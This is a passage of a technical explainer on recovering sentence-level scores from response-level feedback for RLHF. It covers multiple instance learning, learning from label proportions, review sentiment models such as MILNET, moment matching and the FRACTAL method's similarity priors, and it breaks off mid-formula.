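# Inferring sentence-level scores from response-level feedback for RLHF

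## Response labels, sentence scores and the problem of recovering one from the other

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, learn part of their behaviour from judgements of what they write. People or other AI systems usually judge a response as a whole, by scoring it, passing or failing it, or preferring it to another response. The resulting response-level label does not show which sentences led to the judgement. Inferring sentence-level scores means using statistics to estimate this from response-level labels, so that developers can train a model on scores for single sentences without paying anyone to label them all.

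### One number for a whole response

The labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model rates each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make highly rated responses more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the method to Christiano and colleagues, who trained Atari-playing and robotic agents from pairwise comparisons in 2017, and to Ouyang and colleagues, who scaled it up to language models in 2022. The last step normally includes a penalty for drifting far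 from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and too much training against it gives bad results.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert also describes a newer method for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program can pass or fail the result without human judgment. This method also produces one label per response.

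*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) has an example that shows how little one label conveys. Someone asks for the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere. The model answers in four sentences, saying that gravity holds the atmosphere in place, nitrogen is the most common gas, oxygen is second and carbon dioxide is third. Only the carbon dioxide sentence is false, because the third gas is argon. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives the whole text one score, and the training algorithm assigns that score to the final token (a word or piece of a word) and zero to every earlier token. The true sentence about nitrogen and the false one about carbon dioxide therefore share one low score, and training can distinguish them only with many more samples.

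Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment on toxic text that isolates this effect fairly well. They trained the language model GPT-2 twice against the same toxicity classifier, once with a single reward at the end of the text and once with a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward plus a constant, so (discounting aside) the two runs differed only in where the reward was placed. Toxicity, measured as the worst of four samples for each prompt, fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The texts were at most 48 tokens long. Reward placement would probably matter more in longer texts, but the experiment did not test this.

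The same complaint can be stated in terms of information theory. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that a pass or fail carries at most one bit, however long the response, and carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. Reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens before receiving that feedback. The essay covers machine-checked tasks, not preferences, and its upper limit on what a model could learn may be far above what the model does learn.

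The obvious remedy is to have people label the sentences. Researchers treat these labels, called gold sentence labels, as the truth, but most authors call them expensive. *FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that infers sentence scores from response labels on six datasets, attributes the expense to the number of labels and the precision each one requires. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also describes labels on the steps of mathematical solutions as expensive, whereas checking the final answer costs almost nothing.

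Wu and colleagues disagree. Their annotators took about six minutes per question whether they marked faulty spans or stated preferences, and they agreed with one another more often about the spans. But in that time an annotator either marked up one response or compared four responses in all six possible pairs, so marking took about four times as long per response. The responses were also short (the reference answers average some 65 words), so the finding may not apply to a two-page answer.

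Finer labels are hardest to collect for side-by-side comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) already describes plain comparisons as slow and costly to collect at scale, and Makhija and colleagues say that finer labels remain difficult to gather for comparisons even where an annotator could mark up a single response. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the sentences of two responses do not line up. An annotator can say which response is better, but a sentence in one may have no counterpart in the other. The annotator would have to drop the comparison and mark both responses on some absolute scale.

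### Bags, instances and the rule that links them

The statistical problem is older than language models. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, met it in drug design. A drug molecule works by fitting into a pocket on a much larger molecule. It can twist its bonds into many shapes, of which perhaps only one fits, and the measurement shows whether the molecule was active without showing which shape was responsible. The paper compares this to the plight of a locksmith who must work out what kind of key opens a supply room when the staff will only hand over their whole key chains. In symbols, let g be 1 for a shape that fits and 0 for one that does not. The observed result f for a molecule is then

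f = 1 if g = 1 for at least one of its shapes, and f = 0 otherwise.

An inactive result is more informative than an active one because it rules out all of the molecule's shapes, while an active result leaves open which shape was responsible. Dietterich and colleagues tested several algorithms on two sets of 92 and 102 molecules, which people had sorted by whether they smelled of musk. The algorithm that tried to identify the responsible shapes predicted 89% of cases correctly, while those that ignored the ambiguity did very poorly.

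Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) stated the same rule in the vocabulary that the field still uses. A *bag* is the thing that carries a label, and its *instances* are the parts whose labels nobody sees. For language models the bag is the response and the instances are its sentences, or sometimes its steps or tokens. An *aggregation function* is the rule that we assume turns the hidden instance labels into the bag label. For a response B with k sentences, Makhija and colleagues write

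y_B = AGG(y₁, …, yₖ),

where AGG is usually the minimum, the maximum or the average.

*Multiple instance learning* (MIL) applies when the response label is the minimum or maximum of the sentence labels. If 1 means a good sentence and 0 a bad one, the minimum describes a strict judge who passes a response only if every sentence is good. The maximum describes a judge who requires only one good sentence, as when a passage counts as relevant because it contains the answer. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 turns either rule into the other, so a method for one works for both. *Learning from label proportions* (LLP) applies when the response label is the average. With binary labels, we can work out from the average how many sentences are good, but not which ones. LLP developed in settings where individual labels were unavailable because of privacy, expense or the limits of an instrument.

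Training runs through the aggregation function. A model M reads a sentence x and outputs a probability M(x) that its label is 1. Nobody can check that output against a sentence label, since there is none, so the training procedure aggregates the outputs for the whole response and checks the result against the response label. Over N responses the *bag loss* is

L(M) = (1/N) · Σ_B CE( y_B , A(M(x₁), …, M(xₖ)) ).

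Here A is a version of the aggregation function that accepts probabilities, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. For a prediction p, CE equals −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the label is 0. When the response label is an average, CE weights the first penalty by that average and the second by one minus the average. In the version Makhija and colleagues use for the minimum, A returns the lowest prediction in the response. For the average, A returns the mean of the predictions.

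In the earlier answer about the atmosphere, a half-trained model might give the sentences these probabilities of being true: gravity 0.95, nitrogen 0.9, oxygen 0.3, carbon dioxide 0.8. The judge failed the response, so y_B = 0. The minimum is 0.3, so the loss is −log 0.7, about 0.36. Training can reduce this loss by lowering the oxygen sentence's probability further, even though that sentence isn't the reason the response failed. This response alone provides no information that would correct the mistake.

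### What a single label leaves open

Four sentences with binary labels have 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, and each possible response label rules out some of them.

| Assumed rule and response label | Labellings that remain | Of these, labellings in which the carbon dioxide sentence is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum is 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Average is 0.5 | 6 | 3 |

A minimum of 1 means that all four sentences are good. A minimum of 0 rules out only the labelling in which all four are good. If all 16 labellings were equally likely beforehand, this raises the chance that the carbon dioxide sentence is bad only slightly, from 8 in 16 to 8 in 15. An average of 0.5 leaves the six labellings with two good sentences, and the chance stays at one half. Longer responses are more ambiguous. With ten sentences, a minimum of 0 leaves 1,023 possible labellings and an average of 0.5 leaves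 252.

A response label alone cannot determine the labels of the response's sentences unless those sentences all share one label. The minimum, maximum and average all ignore order, so if one assignment of sentence labels fits the response label, any rearrangement of those labels among the sentences fits it too.

A pattern across many bags can settle the sentence scores. Suppose a second response repeats the sentences on gravity, nitrogen and oxygen, ends with argon, and passes. Under the minimum rule, all of its sentences must pass too, so the sentence on carbon dioxide must have caused the other response to fail. Real responses seldom repeat each other word for word, so a model has to generalise from similar sentences, but the logic is the same.

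Jia and colleagues give a condition under which instance labels can be recovered from bag labels in MIL. For any set of error-free instances that occurs in the data, the ratio of failing to passing bags among those containing one of them must not exceed a fixed limit. Loosely, every kind of error-free sentence must sometimes appear in a response that passes. If this condition holds, and the aggregation is a soft maximum over error probabilities that stays close enough to the true maximum, they prove that the correct instance labels uniquely minimise the expected bag loss (ignoring instances that practically never occur). They call the condition mild, and it may be, but the theorem concerns expected loss, which in effect assumes unlimited data. A harmless phrase that appears in a thousand failed responses for every one that passes satisfies the condition, but a model trained on a realistic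 sample would still learn to treat it as an error.

When response labels are averages of sentence scores, a model can learn which kinds of sentence are good only if the proportion of good sentences varies between responses. If every response had an average of 0.5, a model that output 0.5 for every sentence would reach the lowest possible bag loss without learning to distinguish good sentences from bad ones. With varied averages, the model can learn which kinds of sentence tend to appear in responses with high averages.

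Information from outside the labels can also help. For example, a sentence's similarity to the source text can serve as a prior (a rough first guess) for its label.

Both kinds of help depend on two assumptions. One is that the response label is the assumed function of the sentence labels. An answer that named only nitrogen and oxygen would contain no false sentence, but a judge could fairly fail it because the question asked for three gases. A method that assumes the minimum rule would still mark one of that answer's sentences as bad. Wu and colleagues found when designing their annotation scheme that annotators could attribute irrelevance and factual error to particular spans, but incompleteness only to the whole response. The rule also fails when human judges forgive small errors and pass a response that contains a bad sentence. The problem doesn't appear in some test datasets, because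 their makers derived the response labels from the sentences. In the summaries that Makhija and colleagues used, for instance, a summary counts as unsupported exactly when they had tampered with one of its sentences.

The other assumption is that the model's input contains enough information to judge a sentence. "The third most is carbon dioxide" cannot be judged true or false without knowing what is being ranked. Makhija and colleagues supply the question and, where there is one, the source text, but they score each sentence without its neighbours and acknowledge the lost context as a limitation. A model that scores sentences this way cannot detect repetition across them. Mathematical solutions are harder still, because a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore label the solution up to and including each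 step, rather than each step in isolation.

### Measuring inferred scores

Researchers evaluate inferred scores by comparing them with gold sentence labels on a test set. Accuracy is the share of sentences on which the two agree after a cut-off turns the scores into labels. AUC-ROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of positives correctly flagged against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the cut-off falls. This area equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUC-PR is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged sentences that are positive) against recall (the share of positives that are flagged). Guessing gives an AUC-PR of roughly the share of positives in the data.

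The half-trained model above shows how much the measures can differ. It gives scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 to three true sentences and 0.8 to a false one. Two of the three true sentences outrank the false one, so the AUC-ROC is 0.67. AUC-PR, computed by averaging the precision at each true sentence down the ranking, is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 is 50%, while calling every sentence true would give 75%.

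The same thing happens in published results. Makhija and colleagues scored each step in PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions with human labels on the steps, only by its similarity to the question. The AUC-ROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing, but the AUC-PR was 0.876. A model trained on the gold labels reached an AUC-PR of only 0.935, so nearly all of that score comes from most steps being correct. On one of their summary datasets, the similarity score ranked sentences worse than chance, with an AUC-ROC of 0.408, and still had an AUC-PR of 0.829.

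Accuracy is misleading in the same way. In MultiSpanQA, a set of passages where about one sentence in seven contains the answer to a question, the similarity score identified none of the answer sentences but was still 85.1% accurate, compared with 87.2% for the model trained on gold labels. Its AUC-ROC was 0.455. Of the three measures, only AUC-ROC has the same value for random guessing on every dataset.

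## Sentence sentiment from review ratings

Online reviews were an early version of this problem in text. A customer gives a restaurant two stars out of five and writes seven sentences, some of them favourable, and the task is to score each sentence with the star rating as the only label. Websites hold millions of such ratings. Reviews are also easier than most cases, because a reader can usually tell that "the drive-thru was horrible" is a complaint without seeing the rest of the text.

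### Tying the average to the rating

Kotzias, Denil and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Multi-Instance Transfer Learning*, worked with 25,000 film reviews from the website IMDB, each labelled only as positive or negative. The reviews contained about 312,000 sentences. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the review labels and took from it an embedding of each sentence, a list of 24 numbers that should be similar for sentences with similar meanings. A much simpler model, a logistic regression, then turned each embedding xᵢ into a score yᵢ between 0 and 1. It learned by minimising

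J = Σᵢⱼ W(xᵢ, xⱼ) · (yᵢ − yⱼ)² + λ · Σ_g (ȳ_g − s_g)².

In the first term, W measures the similarity of two sentences as exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²), which is close to 1 if their embeddings are nearly the same and close to 0 if the sentences are unrelated. The term therefore penalises giving similar sentences different scores. In the second term, ȳ_g is the average score of the sentences in review g, and s_g is the review's label, 1 or 0. The constant λ balances the two terms. Without the second term, giving every sentence the same score would minimise the objective.

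Strictly speaking, the second term's target is wrong for mixed reviews, because the average sentence score in a positive review can equal 1 only if every sentence scores 1, including complaints. The method can still work because complaints are more common in negative reviews, and both the shared model and the similarity term pull a complaint's score towards the scores of similar complaints. One test review, of a film about Darwin, was rated 8 out of 10 although most of its text was critical. The model scored the first two sentences and the last as positive and the rest as negative, and the average was still positive.

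Kotzias and colleagues labelled 2,000 sentences by hand as positive or negative and tested on half of them. Their model was right on 85.5%, against 84.5% for a tool that Socher and colleagues had trained on labelled phrases. With about 1,000 test sentences, a gap of one point could easily be chance. The gap grew when both systems could leave sentences unclassified. Each classified 76.2% of the sentences, and the scores on those were 92.6% and 84.7%. Kotzias and colleagues' model gave the other quarter scores close to one half (between 0.452 and 0.548), so its ranking of sentences may be more useful than the scores themselves.

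### When matching the average teaches nothing

The second term of that loss is a form of *proportion matching*, the standard method in LLP, which trains a model with a bag loss on averages. Most versions use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in place of squared error. For known class proportions ρ_c and predicted ones ρ̃_c, the loss is

Σ_c ρ_c · log(ρ_c / ρ̃_c),

which differs from the cross-entropy bag loss for averages only by an amount that the model cannot change.

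Suppose one two-sentence review praises the milkshake and complains about the wait, and another praises the staff and complains about cold food. If we know that half the sentences in each review are favourable, three very different models fit these proportions equally well.

| Model | Milkshake | Wait | Staff | Cold food | Average in each review | Chance that both sentences are favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
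| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three have a loss of zero. The flat model is the *trivial solution*, and its loss stays low when the averages differ a little. If two ten-sentence reviews have five and six favourable sentences, a model that outputs 0.55 for everything has a loss of only 0.005 on each, so learning to tell sentences apart would bring almost no reduction in loss. If the averages were 0.1 and 0.9, a model that output 0.5 for everything would have a loss of 0.37 on each, so the possible reduction would be much larger.

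Bags filled at random tend to have similar averages. If 60% of the texts in a collection belong to one class, a random bag of 32 will come within nine points of 60% about two times in three. Chauhan, Wang and Wang (2023) used random bags in *Learning under Label Proportions for Text Classification*, typically with 16 to 32 whole texts in each. The task was to classify each text from the proportions alone. On a set of news articles, some of them extremely partisan, proportion matching gave identical scores for three of the four language models tested, classifying 58.46% of articles correctly. A model that assigns every article to the larger class gets the same scores. A flat model would do this too, since its single prediction puts every article on the same side of the cut-off.

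Chauhan and colleagues blame the KL loss, which can grow without limit and change sharply after a small change in the predictions. They replace it with ½(Σ_c |ρ_c − ρ̃_c|^α)^(2/α), where α is a setting to tune, and add a second term that pushes the embeddings of different texts in a bag apart. Kotzias and colleagues' similarity term has the opposite effect, but on scores. With the language model Longformer, the new loss alone raised accuracy on short film reviews from 55.25% to 84.32%, while training on individual labels gave 88.59%. On the partisan news, it raised accuracy only from 58.46% to 61.53%, and adding the embedding term brought it to 80.00%. The news percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 articles, in which case the first gain would be two articles.

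The new loss depends only on the averages, so the flat model still minimises it whenever the bags share an average. Any benefit must come from easier training or from the added term. The old KL loss with a similar embedding term had already reached 75.38% on the news articles. On a harder task, deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing, Longformer reached 53.03% with either method, compared with 86.37% when trained on individual labels.

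In their experiments, Chauhan and colleagues also reshuffled the texts into new bags on every pass through the data, so each text contributed to many different averages. Reviews do not offer this advantage because a sentence always stays in the same review, and the researchers acknowledge that fixed bags are much harder.

### Matching more than the average

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, trace the weakness of proportion matching to its use of only the first moment, the average. A known proportion contains more information than that. If n of the m instances in a bag are positive, the chance that two different instances drawn from it are both positive is

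n(n − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

This is a second-order moment, and training can compare it with the same quantity computed from the model's predictions. In each review in the table, n is 1 and m is 2, so the target is 0. The flat model gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its loss is now positive. The reversed model still fits perfectly, and higher-order moments would not rule it out, because they too depend only on the number of positive instances. Moment matching therefore favors definite predictions, but determining which ones are right requires reviews with different proportions.

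Ma and colleagues prove that adding moments can only narrow the set of best-fitting models and that the best possible classifier remains in it. The proof assumes that the labels in a bag are independent given the instances. Reviews could violate this assumption, because an ambiguous remark is more likely to be a complaint when the reviewer is hostile. The method is otherwise well suited to reviews, whose sentences are not drawn at random, because it does not require random bags. According to Ma and colleagues, most LLP methods with theoretical guarantees do require them.

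In tests on images, moment matching had the highest average accuracy across all three collections and all three ways of forming bags. Its lead over proportion matching was small in bags of 16, the size closest to a typical review, at 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points. In random bags of 64 from the collection CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 84.1%. The largest gain was on blood cells of 13 types, grouped mostly by patient, where macro-F1 rose from 29 to 70. (F1 combines precision and recall for one class, and macro-F1 averages it equally over the classes, so rare cell types count as much as common ones.) Patients tend to have similar mixes of blood cells, which may be why proportion matching did so badly. Both results are somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues report each method's best result on the test data.

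They chose moments because computing the exact probability of a set of class counts requires too much computation when there are many classes. The amount they cite grows as m^(q−1) · log m for m instances and q classes. With two classes this is only m · log m, so a developer could probably use the exact probability if sentences are classed only as good or bad.

Neither approach transfers directly to star ratings, because a rating is not a count. Four stars out of five on a nine-sentence review would mean 7.2 favourable sentences. We could round that number, but customers may not choose stars in proportion to their favourable sentences. The same problem affects other LLP methods that infer pseudo-labels under a proportion constraint.

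### Letting the model weigh the sentences

Angelidis and Lapata (2017), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, dropped the assumption that every sentence counts equally. Their model, MILNET, predicts a review's rating as a weighted average of sentence predictions, and it learns the weights from the ratings as well. (They use "multiple instance learning" in a broad sense that includes averages.)

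An encoder first converts each sentence into a vector vᵢ of 300 numbers. It slides small pattern detectors over every run of three, four and five words and keeps each detector's strongest response. A classifier, the same for all sentences, then turns the vector into probabilities for the possible ratings:

pᵢ = softmax(W_c · vᵢ + b_c).

Softmax converts any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. For restaurant reviews, pᵢ has five entries, one for each rating from one star to five. The classifier's only input is the sentence.

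The weights come from a separate part of the model, called *attention*. A recurrent network reads the sentence vectors forwards and backwards and produces a new vector hᵢ for each sentence that also reflects its neighbours. After a further transformation to hᵢ′, the model compares it with a learned vector h_a and normalises the results:

aᵢ = exp(hᵢ′ · h_a) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ′ · h_a).

The weights in a review sum to 1. The predicted distribution for the whole review is Σᵢ aᵢ · pᵢ, and the loss is the negative log probability that this distribution gives to the actual rating. Combining instance predictions with learned weights is a form of *attention pooling*.

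After training, each sentence's polarity score is the sum of its five rating probabilities, weighted by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 give a polarity of −0.6. Angelidis and Lapata also tried a *gated* score, which multiplies the polarity by the sentence's weight aᵢ and so moves sentences with little weight towards neutral.

They trained on four fifths of about 335,000 Yelp reviews of local businesses and 348,000 IMDB film reviews, and kept the rest for validation and testing. For evaluation they built SPOT, a set of 100 Yelp and 97 IMDB reviews in which three annotators labelled every sentence as negative, neutral or positive. The annotators also labelled each clause, because a sentence such as "I didn't enjoy most of them, but the burger was brilliant" has no single right label. The table gives macro-F1 over the three classes.

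| Method | Yelp sentences | Yelp clauses | IMDB sentences | IMDB clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class for everything | 19.0 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 21.5 |
| Sentiment dictionary with grammar rules | 56.5 | 58.2 | 53.2 | 60.4 |
| Classifier trained on SPOT's gold labels | 56.2 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 63.0 |
| Attention, but one prediction per review (gated) | 56.6 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| MILNET (gated) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |

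MILNET did best on whole sentences and about as well as the alternatives on clauses, except that the classifier trained on gold labels was clearly better on IMDB clauses. That classifier had only one or two thousand labels, so the comparison shows that many ratings can replace a small number of gold labels. MILNET needed only a few thousand rated reviews to outperform that classifier on three of the four sets. MILNET also relied on some gold labels, since Angelidis and Lapata used SPOT's to choose the two cut-offs that separate negative, neutral and positive.

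When people compared short summaries made from MILNET's highest- and lowest-scoring clauses or sentences, 55% found the clause version more informative and 36% the sentence version. But 70% found the sentence version more coherent.

### Is a rating the average of its sentences?

Angelidis and Lapata also trained MILNET without attention, predicting the rating from a plain average. Attention raised macro-F1 from 45.7 to 60.0 on IMDB sentences, from 38.4 to 57.7 on IMDB clauses, and from 46.8 to 59.6 on Yelp clauses. These figures are for ungated scores, which use the attention weights only during training, so the weights must have changed what the sentence classifier learned.

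The likely reason is neutral sentences. Under a plain average, "I had the pierogis" in a five-star review has to help raise the average to five stars, so the classifier learns to treat it as praise. With attention, the model can give the sentence a small weight instead of raising its score. The results in *Every Bite Is an Experience* (2021) fit this explanation. The paper's sentiment classifier was trained on the star ratings of short Yelp reviews, without any aggregation function, and then applied to single sentences. On 952 labelled sentences, almost all its errors involved neutral ones, and it very rarely confused praise with complaint.

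Plain averaging does much better when there are no neutral sentences. On two sets of 1,000 clearly positive or negative sentences, a later version of Kotzias and colleagues' averaging method scored 86.3% for Yelp and 86.0% for IMDB, against 94.0% and 91.9% for MILNET. When Angelidis and Lapata gave that method MILNET's sentence vectors, its scores rose to 93.2% and 91.0%. So most of the gap came from MILNET's better vectors, although MILNET had used attention to learn them.

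So averaging separates praise from complaint reasonably well but is poor at recognising sentences that express neither. This does not mean that a few sentences decide the rating. Angelidis and Lapata's paper opens with a two-star restaurant review that has roughly two favourable sentences, three unfavourable and two mixed. Weighting them equally would give a little under three stars. The complaint about the half-hour wait may have counted for more than the praise for the milkshake, or the complaints may have been stronger than the praise, in which case a plain average of graded scores would still work.

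Attention weights indicate where the opinions are, but they can't be used to determine which explanation is right. The comparison model in the fourth row of the table combines the sentence vectors before making a single prediction, so every sentence starts with the review's score. Multiplying that score by each sentence's attention weight raised the model's F1 on neutral Yelp sentences from 4.7 to 36.6. But the weights are never negative, so they don't distinguish praise from complaint. In one four-star review, the model gave a sentence complaining of lukewarm food a weight of 0.22, more than either of the other sentences it extracted, and scored it as favourable, at +0.23. MILNET scored the clause about the lukewarm food at −0.10, and the negative sign came from its sentence classifier.

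The weights and the sentence scores can also compensate for each other. Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance that a two-sentence review is favourable. It could score the sentences 0.9 and 0.1 with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, or 0.5 and 0.1 with equal weights. Both versions fit the review label equally well, but only the first treats the opening sentence as clear praise. Other reviews with similar sentences narrow the choice but may not settle it. Because the weights sum to 1, they also get smaller on average as reviews get longer, so the same sentence tends to have a gated score closer to neutral in a long review than in a short one.

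A direct test would need reviewers to mark which sentences mattered to their rating. SPOT's annotators judged each sentence's sentiment, not its importance, and they had not given the star ratings themselves.

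## Answer sentences and unsupported sentences from one label per text

The rule for combining sentence scores into one label is much clearer in search and summarisation than in customer reviews, where nobody knows exactly how a customer arrives at a star rating. A passage gets the maximum of its sentence scores, because one sentence with the answer is enough, while a summary gets the minimum, because the source must support every sentence. Makhija and colleagues tested FRACTAL, their method of adding outside information about single sentences to the bag loss, on two datasets of each kind.

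In one FRACTAL example, the question is who were the last people to be hanged in England. The retrieved passage has four sentences. The first two describe a gallows that Wandsworth prison kept until 1994, the third names two men executed in August 1964, and the fourth names a man executed in Scotland a year earlier. The passage's label shows only that the passage contains an answer. FRACTAL gave the third sentence a 1 and the others a 0.

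### Where the labels came from

That question comes from MultiSpanQA, a dataset whose creators had marked the words that answer each question. Makhija and colleagues labelled a sentence 1 if it overlapped with the marked words and 0 otherwise. Every passage contains an answer, so for half of the samples they extracted a stretch of text without one and labelled it irrelevant. These irrelevant passages presumably share their topic with the relevant ones, so a model can't succeed just by recognising the topic. The training set has about 5,000 passages with nine sentences each.

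In the other retrieval dataset, FiRA, annotators had graded individual words in a paragraph from 0 to 4 for their relevance to a query. The researchers averaged the annotators' grades for each word and gave each sentence the highest average among its words. A paragraph's grade is the highest of its sentence grades.

WikiCatSum contains source documents and Wikipedia-style opening sections about films and animals, and AquaMuSe contains summaries that answer a question using several documents. Both come with reference summaries only, so Makhija and colleagues had to create the unsupported summaries themselves. They counted every sentence in a reference summary as supported, without filtering out errors, and then altered the summaries in two ways. For word replacement, they hid some of the proper nouns, numbers and verbs and had the language model BERT fill the gaps. For sentence replacement,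 they removed some of the sentences, but never all, and had Google's PaLM 2 write each new one from the text before it. They labelled the altered sentences 0 and left the others at 1.

One reference summary describes the gold spangle, a moth with a wingspan of 42 to 50 mm that lives in Europe and western Siberia. Word replacement changed something in all seven sentences, including the moth's range, which became western North America, and its wingspan, which became 16 to 25 mm. Sentence replacement altered only two of the seven. One new sentence describes the moth as fairly common in the north of Britain.

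The new sentence may well be true, and the source documents may support it. In an AquaMuSe example, the new sentence says that an Indian dancer also campaigned for animal welfare. The dancer is evidently Rukmini Devi Arundale, who did campaign for it. So some sentences that the gold labels mark as unsupported could be supported, and Makhija and colleagues report no check of them. *DocNLI* (2021), whose method they adapted, describes a manual check of 200 altered summaries, none of which was true given its source. But that check covered whole summaries, which a single false detail is enough to make false, and the summaries had been altered heavily.

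A model could also detect altered text from its grammar or capitalization, without comparing it with the source. The check in *DocNLI* found small grammatical errors, such as a date with the year in the wrong place. In the moth example, the reference summary is entirely in lower case, while the sentence about Britain has capitals. Makhija and colleagues don't report a test in which the model was given no source documents, so their results may overstate how well it would find errors in an ordinary machine-written summary, where one model wrote both the good and the bad sentences.

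They made the task harder than necessary by including only one version of each summary, either intact or altered. If the training data had both versions, the intact version's label would show that the sentences the two share are supported, so only the altered sentences could explain the altered version's label. Real feedback rarely comes in such pairs, so leaving them out made the test fairer.

### The network and the bag loss

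Sentence-T5 Large, an existing language model that converts text into vectors, encodes the sentence along with the question, the source documents, or both. A small network with two hidden layers and 73,728 parameters then turns the vectors into a score. The encoder processes documents of more than 2,000 tokens in 1,000-token pieces, and learned attention weights combine the pieces into one vector.

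This design takes little compute, but the small network receives the source documents only in compressed form. A single vector for a long document might lose details such as whether a wingspan is 42 mm or 16 mm. The network may then have to score a sentence partly by how plausible it sounds.

For each sentence x the model M outputs a probability for every possible label from 0 to C. C is 1 for MultiSpanQA and the summaries and 4 for FiRA. The *soft label* is the average of the possible labels weighted by their probabilities:

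ỹ(x) = Σ_ℓ ℓ · M(x)[ℓ].

With two labels, a sentence's soft label is its probability of a 1. On FiRA, a sentence with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for grades 0, 1 and 2 has a soft label of 0.7. The bag loss takes its prediction for the whole text from the sentence with the lowest soft label (for summaries) or the highest (for passages).

So only one sentence per text affects the bag loss in each training step. In an earlier version of the paper, from April 2024, Makhija and colleagues note that the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model, is zero for every sentence except the lowest-scoring one. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) explains that if a sound occurs several times in a recording and only the strongest moment receives an error signal, the model may easily miss the other occurrences. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning*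 (2024) similarly notes that, in MIL generally, a network has to recognise only some of the positive instances to classify a bag correctly, so it may have no incentive to learn the harder ones.

In the moth summary with seven altered sentences, one very low score would bring the loss close to zero and leave the other six sentences uncorrected. Supported summaries give more complete information, because the loss stays high until every sentence has a high score.

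### Hints about single sentences

FRACTAL's remedy is to give the model a rough target for every sentence. This *point prior* comes from cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and ranges from −1 to 1. For a sentence x and a reference text U, it is

p_x = ½ · (1 + cos(x, U)).

U is the question in the retrieval tasks and the source document in the summary tasks. The penalty is the cross-entropy between p_x and the soft label, divided by C. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.6 gives a prior of 0.8. The cross-entropy is then lowest, at 0.50, when the model also predicts 0.8, and it rises to 1.86 if the model predicts 0.1. So the point prior pulls each score towards the value computed from the similarity, rather than towards a clear yes or no.

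The *pair prior* concerns two sentences, x and z. It is ½ · (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their vectors, and Makhija and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the two sentences have the same label. If a and b are the soft labels of the two sentences, again divided by C, the penalty for a prior of p is

|p − ab| · |p − (1 − a)(1 − b)|.

The idea resembles the similarity term that Kotzias and colleagues used for film reviews, but here a low prior is also meant to push two sentences towards different labels. Trying some values in the printed formula shows that it does this only weakly.

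| Prior p | Penalty if both sentences score 1, or both 0 | Penalty if one scores 1 and the other 0 | Penalty if both score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

With a prior of 1, the formula works as intended, giving no penalty for equal labels and a penalty of 1 for different labels. With a prior of 0, the two sentences should have different labels, but the penalty is also 0 when both are labelled 1. The formula then penalises only intermediate scores. For any prior p, the penalty for definite labels is p(1 − p) if they are equal and p² if they differ, so different labels have the lower penalty when p is between 0 and 0.5. This advantage is largest at p = 0.25, where it is only 0.125, and a model can avoid the penalty there altogether by scoring both sentences 0.5. A penalty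 on the distance between p and ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), the chance of equal labels if the two are independent, would treat priors of 0 and 1 alike.

The flaw probably matters little in practice, because a prior falls below 0.5 only when two sentence vectors are negatively correlated, which should be rare for sentences on the same subject. High priors are a more serious problem. An unsupported sentence in a summary is usually about the same thing as its supported neighbours, so a high pair prior wrongly pushes it towards their label.

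The formula in Makhija and colleagues' 2024 version had a different fault. It compared the prior only with the product ab, so it penalized two similar sentences if both scored 0. Correcting this made almost no difference on WikiCatSum, where the model with both priors had an AUC-ROC of 0.641 before the correction and 0.639 after.

The total loss is a weighted sum,

L = λ · L_bag + λ₁ · L_point + λ₂ · L_pair,

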